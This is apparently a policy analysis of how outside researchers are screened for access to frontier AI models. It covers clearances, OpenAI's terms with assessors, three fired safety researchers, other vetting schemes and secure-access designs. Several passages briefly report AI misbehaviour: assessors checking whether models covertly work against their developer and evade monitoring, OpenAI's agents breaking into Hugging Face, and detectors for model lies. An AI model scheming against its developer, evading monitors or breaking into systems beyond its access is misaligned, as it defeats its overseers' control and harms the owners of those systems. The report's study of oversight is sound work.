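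Suppose a researcher spends two months on the NSA's classified tests of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. A year later, she wants to publish a blog post arguing that a company overstated the safety of its newest model. She hasn't used any classified information, but the subject is close to her classified work, so she may have to submit the post for review first. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but even if they remove nothing, a delay of several weeks could make the post useless to anyone deciding whether to adopt the model.

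Under a broader rule, contractors can't publish even unclassified information about a classified contract unless the government reviews it first. Someone with only a Secret clearance usually has no general duty to submit her writing for review, but her employer's contract could restrict what she says about the project.

The government can also hold back its own findings. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the June 2026 order on testing frontier models, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. If so, a cleared academic might work on a useful assessment that the public never sees. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

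### The trusted partner list

The government's "trusted partners" can use some models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place among them as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The White House has published no criteria for getting one.

This is worse for critics than a clearance. An applicant for a clearance can read the guidelines in advance, and a contractor's employee who is refused one gets written reasons. A research group left off the list can't tell whether officials thought it insecure, considered its work unimportant or objected to something it had published. Officials may not be excluding critics, but outsiders can't check.

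De Mooy thinks a developer whose model the government restricts should get a written explanation, with only narrow redactions for national security, and a chance to appeal to a different authority. Giving researchers the same protections would make it harder for officials to exclude a critic and invent a reason afterwards, though it would not guarantee the critic a place.

### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

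Developers have the same three powers, mostly through contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of any model that wasn't yet publicly available on the proposed publication date, and any work testers had produced with that model.

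That restriction weakens once OpenAI releases the model, but it could last indefinitely for a model that OpenAI keeps withholding. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. One agreement also made its own terms confidential, so a tester needed OpenAI's permission to explain what it had agreed to.

OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that no payment depends on the results. It has approved reports by Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI), among others.

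In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November vary a good deal. The terms below are the ones thezvi quotes or describes.

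| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether monitoring would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and must confirm what staff say before Apollo publishes it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | The scope is narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
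| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Apollo negotiated the most detailed protection for its right to publish. It will write two public reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement. The 2025 contract that made its own terms secret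 gave testers no such right.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apollo can suggest people. Assessors approached by other employees must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That requirement might deter an employee who wanted to report a problem privately.

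Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can publish it. If the logs are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is fair in that an engineer can be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and embarrassing account out of the report.

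Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His former colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked why this was necessary given Altman's promise.

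OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

The published terms support the critics on whether OpenAI kept its promise, because employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. The terms support OpenAI on the narrower point that access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring records goes well beyond what testers usually got. thezvi welcomes the investigations as valuable but considers the access nothing like an employee's, and adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier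 AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo lasts four months, and its arrangement with Transluce lasts six weeks.

Assessors accept such terms because they have little bargaining power. In late September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee has, but seven weeks later it accepted less. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that companies "can almost dictate terms". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

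METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It said it takes no other payment from them.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research team that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The three were employees with their own duties to the company, so their case is only indirectly relevant to outside researchers, who depend on people like them for information.

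The two sides disagree about the reason. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

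Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied it and invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts.

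OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter. The letter asked the company to keep its promise on outside auditors, make sure people could still monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts.

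Without the details of the alleged violations, outsiders can't tell whether all three researchers broke a rule or OpenAI enforced the rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. A company may have legal reasons not to publish those details, as thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Either way, the remaining staff had reason to be careful about what they told METR. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would also help an honest company, because it could point to the rule somebody had broken.

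If these had been clearance decisions about contractor staff, the three would have been told in writing what they were supposed to have done and given a chance to respond before a judge. They might still have lost their access, since adjudicators also consider mishandling of a company's private information.

### Could a clearance protect a critic?

Supporters of clearances can reasonably argue that clearances would leave critics freer than developers do. None of the 13 guidelines concerns an applicant's opinion of AI companies, and the allegiance guideline does not cover signing a petition to slow down AI development. A researcher might have to explain her published work, but a critic of OpenAI whose finances are in order should usually have as good a chance of being cleared as an admirer of the company.

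A government clearance could also take away a company's power to refuse entry, if a law required developers to admit any qualified, cleared researcher whom an agency nominated. OpenAI could not then reject someone for writing a harsh report about its last model. This advantage would come from the duty to admit researchers rather than the clearance itself, and no such duty exists. Under the present voluntary arrangements, a developer can still refuse a researcher who has a Top Secret clearance.

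The agency would also choose the nominees. It might readily nominate a critic of a company it distrusted, but be less willing to nominate someone who had criticised the agency itself or who was likely to embarrass a company whose models it used in its classified work.

Supporters can also point out that cleared people often criticise the government. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office have access to classified programmes and publish critical reports about the clearance system itself. The JASON group, a panel of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government on secret matters since 1960. In 1966 several of its members wrote a classified study arguing against the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 2009 the group found that the United States could extend the lives of its existing nuclear warheads for decades, which weakened the case for designing new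 ones.

These examples show that a clearance is compatible with strong criticism, but the critics had other protections. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. JASON chooses its own members, most of whom have university jobs to go back to. Even so, the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the group kept going because the nuclear weapons agency took over its funding. The 1966 study also stayed secret for more than 35 years, so it could influence officials but not the public.

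In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but didn't give them their jobs back. An outside AI researcher on a four-month contract would have even less protection.

Whistleblower law would protect cleared researchers in some cases. Congress has barred agencies from using clearance decisions to punish people for lawful disclosures, and since 2018 the ban has covered employees of contractors and grant recipients. The disclosure must concern something like a broken law, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. A disclosure of classified information must go to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee in Congress.

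If a cleared evaluator told an inspector general that officials had hidden a model's ability to help build a virus, this law would probably protect her. If she gave the same classified evidence to a newspaper, she could go to prison. If she argued in an article that the government's tests were badly designed, the Constitution might protect her, but this law might not, because poor test design isn't necessarily gross mismanagement. Someone who suffers retaliation can complain to an inspector general and eventually to a panel of inspectors general. The law doesn't provide for a lawsuit over the clearance decision itself, so the remedy depends on officials whom the president has shown he can remove.

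### Critics who never apply

Some critics would never apply. A researcher may object to working with intelligence agencies, dislike the idea of officials reading her articles for the rest of her life, or expect to be refused because she once leaked a document. Others might apply and then write more cautiously. A count of refusals would miss both groups, so the 98 percent of clearance cases that end favourably can't show that critics are getting in.

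A small difference in who applies can noticeably change a pool of testers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers have the right skills and 20 of them are severe critics of the industry. If half of the critics and a tenth of the others decide not to apply, 82 people remain, 10 of them severe critics. The critics' share falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent without the government rejecting anyone.

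This could also happen under a developer's scheme. Someone who has just called a company dishonest may not want to ask it for access, and she may not trust its confidentiality agreement. But she could apply to another developer, whereas if a government required clearances across the industry, a critic who lost hers would lose access to every developer's withheld models.

Researchers would be less likely to hold back criticism if they needed a clearance only to get copyable weights or permission to alter a model, because they could still query models, publish the results and criticise everyone involved without asking the government. The risk would be greatest for the embedded evaluators who can see how a developer behaves in private. They are few enough for officials to know by name, and they would be the hardest to replace if they stopped speaking out.

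## What other ways of screening researchers exist?

Other fields already let outsiders handle dangerous germs, private records and company data without a security clearance. OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give selected users access to less restricted models. These schemes differ most in who decides and what applicants can do if refused.

| Scheme | Who decides | What they check | Typical time | Who can't get in | After a refusal |
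|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' trusted-access programmes | OpenAI or Anthropic | Identity, professional purpose, account security | A few minutes for most people at OpenAI's identity stage | People in countries the company doesn't serve; at Anthropic, anyone without a paid plan | No appeal at OpenAI |
| US check for work with dangerous germs | A federal health or agriculture agency, using the FBI's findings | Criminal, immigration, mental health and terrorism records | Usually weeks | People in categories that Congress listed | Written appeal within 180 days |
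| EU access to platform data | A national regulator | Employer, independence, funding, data security, the project | About 80 working days | People without a qualifying research organisation | Reasons from the regulator, then remedies under national law |
| UK accredited researchers | The UK Statistics Authority | Qualifications, training, the project | About a day of training, plus weeks for the project | People with no quantitative training or experience | Supply what was missing and apply again |

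### Developers' own programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, partly because its safeguards were blocking people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in code can come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. The wording may be identical, so OpenAI also checks the user. An outside service called Persona verifies the user's identity. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by a user in the forum thread *Cyber authentication failure*, most people finish this step in a few minutes.

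In April, OpenAI added higher tiers to its cybersecurity programme for people who could show they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Applicants give extra identification and describe their professional use of the model. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures won't prevent all misuse and that it combines them with other safeguards.

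Anthropic's version, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*, has had three tiers since 6 October 2026 and covers Claude Mythos 5.1 as well as less powerful models. According to an earlier description of the programme, users had to let Anthropic retain their data. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* reports a similar programme for life scientists.

Applicants have little recourse if something goes wrong. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's support staff told a rejected user that the company allowed no retries or appeals, couldn't override the result and couldn't explain it further. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user reported losing access in July 2026 when a paid plan lapsed and not regaining it after paying again. One complaint doesn't show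 how often this happens, but without an appeal, a software fault can shut someone out as effectively as a deliberate rejection. Neither company generally owes a stranger access, so a rejected researcher's main option is to try another developer.

These programmes also suit a narrow group. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI's scheme covers only cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who studies whether models deceive their users has no job in cyber defence to cite. The programmes relax the limits on what a model will answer, which is the second rung of the ladder of access. A researcher who wants to examine a model's internals needs a separate agreement.

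Anthropic chose organisations for its early Mythos programme partly by how much damage an attack on them could do. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that, for most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Selecting by potential damage is sensible for water companies, but university laboratories would seldom qualify.

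### The FBI's check for dangerous germs

Since 2003, people in the United States who work with certain germs and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus, have needed a security risk assessment. A registered laboratory puts the person forward, and the person gives the FBI fingerprints and a form. The FBI then searches government databases. Unlike clearance investigators and adjudicators, it doesn't interview neighbours or weigh the person's whole life.

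Congress barred several groups of people from access, including people charged with or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and people whom a court or other authority has committed to a mental institution. It also barred citizens of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. The government can refuse others whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years.

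This check would suit a withheld model better than a clearance because it doesn't require the work to be classified and most foreigners can pass it. Chinese or British citizens, for example, are not automatically excluded. Like a clearance, though, it would be a problem for a researcher who uses cannabis at weekends. It is also only a database search, so a spy with a clean record would probably pass.

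### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He was innocent, and the Justice Department later settled with him for about $5.8 million.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the same institute, had acted alone. He had a security clearance and had helped investigators analyse the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed it in 2010.

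Much of the scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores that was in Ivins's care but that more than 100 people had access to. The FBI found that the spores in the letters shared several rare genetic variations with those in the flask. In 2011, a National Research Council committee agreed that the results were consistent with the letter spores having come from the flask, but said that the science alone couldn't prove it. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office criticised the FBI for not properly establishing how reliable its genetic tests were or how much uncertainty they carried. The FBI replied that the genetics was only one part of its case, which also relied on Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his behaviour.

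A panel of behavioural experts who read Ivins's psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The Army could have found much of this information but hadn't looked for it. If the FBI was right that Ivins was responsible for the attack, it was partly a result of failing to carry out the vetting properly. If he wasn't responsible, the gap the panel found in the vetting had nothing to do with the attack. The FBI's newer database check might not have stopped him either, since someone can have serious psychiatric problems without ever being committed to an institution. Ivins kept working with dangerous germs for years after that check came into force.

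The case started an argument about whether biologists should join "personnel reliability" programmes like those for people who handle nuclear weapons, with medical reviews and regular reports from supervisors. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a new national programme. It found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would be dangerous and worried that they would drive scientists out of the field. People may also avoid psychiatric treatment if they expect to lose their jobs over it.

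As a compromise, the government issued rules in 2012 that require laboratories handling the most dangerous germs to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Each laboratory designs its own procedure. A developer could do the same for embedded evaluators, but unlike a laboratory assessing its own staff, it would be judging people who had come to find its faults. An evaluator's employer could instead make the assessment and certify the result.

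### Researchers who study online platforms

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which researchers may request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request the data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

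Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base. Ireland's media regulator handles many requests because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator doesn't examine their debts or family ties. Researchers outside the EU can apply if their project concerns risks within it.

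If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A company can therefore dispute how access is given, but it can't reject a researcher because it disliked their earlier work. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data under another part of Article 40.

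Article 40 is the best existing example of a screen that comes with a duty to admit people, but it is slow. The regulator has about 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send a request, while Transluce's whole assessment at OpenAI took six weeks. The independence rule could also exclude companies that test models for profit, even if they are better at it than most universities. An AI version would need a faster procedure for tests that inform a release decision, and rules for commercial evaluators whose fees don't depend on the results.

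### The Five Safes

National statistics offices let outside researchers analyse the tax, health and census records they hold on millions of people. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed an approach called the Five Safes in the early 2000s, and other countries have since copied it. Officials ask whether the people, project, setting, data and outputs are each safe. Safety is a matter of degree, so strong protection in one area can make up for weaker protection in another.

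Under the UK scheme, a researcher needs a suitable degree or about three years of quantitative experience. They must also take a short course, pass a test and sign a declaration. Less experienced researchers can get provisional accreditation and work under supervision. The UK Statistics Authority publishes the names of accredited researchers and approves each project separately. Someone who unlawfully discloses personal information can be imprisoned for up to two years.

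The statistics office checks character only lightly, and its criteria don't include nationality, although users normally have to work from within the UK. The office can accept a light check because researchers never take the records away. Names and addresses are removed, researchers analyse the records on a secure system with no ordinary internet connection, and staff inspect every result before releasing it.

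Checking outputs would be harder for AI models than for statistical data. A statistician can usually tell whether a table identifies somebody, but a model's answer might contain a dangerous instruction that only a biologist would recognise. An inspector employed by the developer might also be tempted to hold back embarrassing results. An independent inspector would need enough expertise to tell dangerous details from findings that are only embarrassing.

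### Designs that require less trust

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that developers let auditors examine models in secure reading rooms modelled on SCIFs. Auditors would leave their phones outside and have full access to the model inside. The proposal responds partly to a leak in January 2024. The French developer Mistral had given a model to a business partner, and one of the partner's employees put it online. The partner was not an auditor, but an auditor with a copy of a model could leak it in the same way.

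They also suggest locked-down laptops that connect to the developer's servers but have no USB port or printer connection. The researcher would have only a screen and a keyboard, and the developer could lock the machine remotely if it detected unusual activity.

Secure rooms protect weights much better than they protect company secrets. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and a thief photographs a screen showing 5,000 characters of them every second, copying the whole model would take more than six years without a break. But the same thief could photograph a description of a new training method in a second, or remember it.

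Volkov and colleagues leave the costs to later work and don't know how much the rooms would slow auditors down. A private room would need government accreditation only if it held classified information, so a developer could otherwise avoid the long wait.

**Remote tools** that keep the weights on the developer's servers still need other controls. Charnock and colleagues suggest recording what each user does, making accounts expire automatically, and dividing tasks so that no one person has access to everything. For in-person visits, they suggest escorts and document rooms.

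For some tests, a developer can offer more data instead of deeper access. Goyal and colleagues scored lie detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one internal layer. A developer could therefore get nearly the same result from researchers with less access, who would need less screening. But even with full access and all the data, the average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that weren't in the detectors' training data.

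**Logging** inputs and outputs shows the developer how evaluators test, and the company could then train its next model to pass those tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends test environments that the developer can't observe or influence. To satisfy both developers and evaluators, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

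### What the privacy trials allowed

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people learn something from data or a model without seeing it directly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials that used software from the non-profit OpenMined.

In the first trial, in 2023, researchers studied whether the French video platform Dailymotion's algorithm gave extra prominence to sexually suggestive videos. The company loaded its data onto a secure server and gave the researchers invented data to write and test their code with. The researchers then submitted the code with an explanation of their question. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and ran the code on the real data, and the researchers received the answer without seeing the records. They found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. The arrangement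 also spared both sides a long legal review.

The second trial involved Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute wanted to ask a model questions about biology without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private. They put the questions and the weights into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it has run. Anthropic could see the code for the test but not the questions. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

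Neither side risked a real secret in this rehearsal, because the biology questions and the model (GPT-2) were already public. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved and larger models mainly need more engineering. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious. They say the tools must become more efficient and less burdensome to operate, and that an enclave requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

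Dailymotion could refuse any question, and in the second trial Anthropic and the institute could each refuse any computation. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in every deployment so far, the system's owner has kept the right to approve or deny all research questions. The technology can remove a company's excuse that an answer would expose its secrets, but it can't make the company allow the question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could, and point to a US bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply the data.

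Approving each question in advance also works better for standard tests, which have a fixed list of questions, than for research on a model's internals. Someone doing that research may find something odd and want to try six new analyses the same morning. If the developer takes two days to approve each one, a week's work could take most of a month.

### Proposals for AI evaluators

Hurel and colleagues' 2026 framework for RUSI combines many of these measures. It came out of three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It matches each danger to technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns responsibility for them. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls, such as systems that prevent export and logins that expire. They share responsibility for nearly all the others with evaluators, including security training and agreements to report a breach. Evaluators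 would also have their security assessed before they got access.

Hurel and colleagues want the industry to agree on names for levels of access, develop shared security standards, and update both as evidence comes in. They also warn against letting security concerns obstruct important evaluations. Their framework mentions screening people but doesn't set out what a screen should examine or how a rejected evaluator could appeal, so developers could adopt every control in it and still choose which critics get access.

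Another approach bases screening on the attackers a developer needs to withstand. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels for AI developers, the highest of which, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A draft SL5 standard has since included deeper checks for people with deeper access, much like Just Security's proposal to match checks to the harm a person's access could do. RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Few outside researchers would need vetting at that level unless they could access the model weights or the systems that protect them.

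Brundage and colleagues propose regulating AI auditors as a profession, much as the United States regulates the accountants who audit public companies. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, with extra endorsements for specialist subjects. A separate oversight body would check their work and could revoke their credentials. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they examined, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before taking certain roles. An auditor who leaked a secret could be barred from auditing as well as sued.

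This would screen mainly for the skill, independence and discipline to do the job, rather than for the risk that somebody might betray a developer. It would also make it harder for developers to refuse access, because an independent mediator would settle disputes and auditors could count it against a company in their report if it withheld information without a good reason. However, auditors would still depend financially on developers unless someone changed who pays. Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

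Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from the proposal, helped write it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At those levels, auditors would rely least on what the company tells them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits of frontier developers, but its introduction didn't create an accreditation system. For now, an evaluator can't get a professional licence that every developer accepts.

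### The lightest screening for each rung

The matches below come from the author's reasoning. They apply only if the developer also uses the controls in the last column. Without those controls, a researcher would need closer screening.

| Rung | Lightest screening that answers the main dangers | Controls it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Queries to a public model | None beyond an ordinary account | Safeguards in the model and limits on bulk copying |
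| 2. Queries to an unreleased or less restricted model | Proof of identity, and confirmation of the project by an employer or referee; an FBI-style records check for weapons tests | Individual logins, records of use and a fixed end date |
| 3. Internal activations and training checkpoints | Accreditation based on skill, security training and conflicts of interest, plus approval of the project | Remote tools that don't release the weights |
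| 4. Source code and internal discussions | The same accreditation, with closer checks of past employment, outside work and financial ties | Monitored devices, limits on what each person sees, and a second person to approve any change |
| 5. Copyable weights | A deep check that includes a search of government files for foreign intelligence links, repeated while access lasts | A secured site, two people present and no copying without approval |

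A developer should first ask whether the researcher needs the fifth rung. Someone who wants to retrain a model and see how it changes can often do so on the developer's servers, where the lighter screening for the fourth rung is enough.

The second rung covers very different kinds of work. A researcher who asks an unreleased model about its political opinions needs little screening beyond an identity check. Someone who asks a model without safeguards to design a virus could do serious harm with a single good answer. The records check would take a few weeks and require that person to give up some privacy, but it wouldn't exclude most foreigners.

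A full clearance is still useful in a few cases, because no private accreditation can replace it for classified work such as the government's nuclear and cyber tests.

A clearance also provides a more thorough check at the fifth rung, and sometimes at the fourth for people who could learn a developer's most valuable methods. The government has no established service for checking outside researchers that thoroughly without a clearance, so an existing clearance gives a developer evidence that it can't easily get elsewhere. The developer would still have to check for conflicts of interest, because a cleared person can own shares in a rival company.
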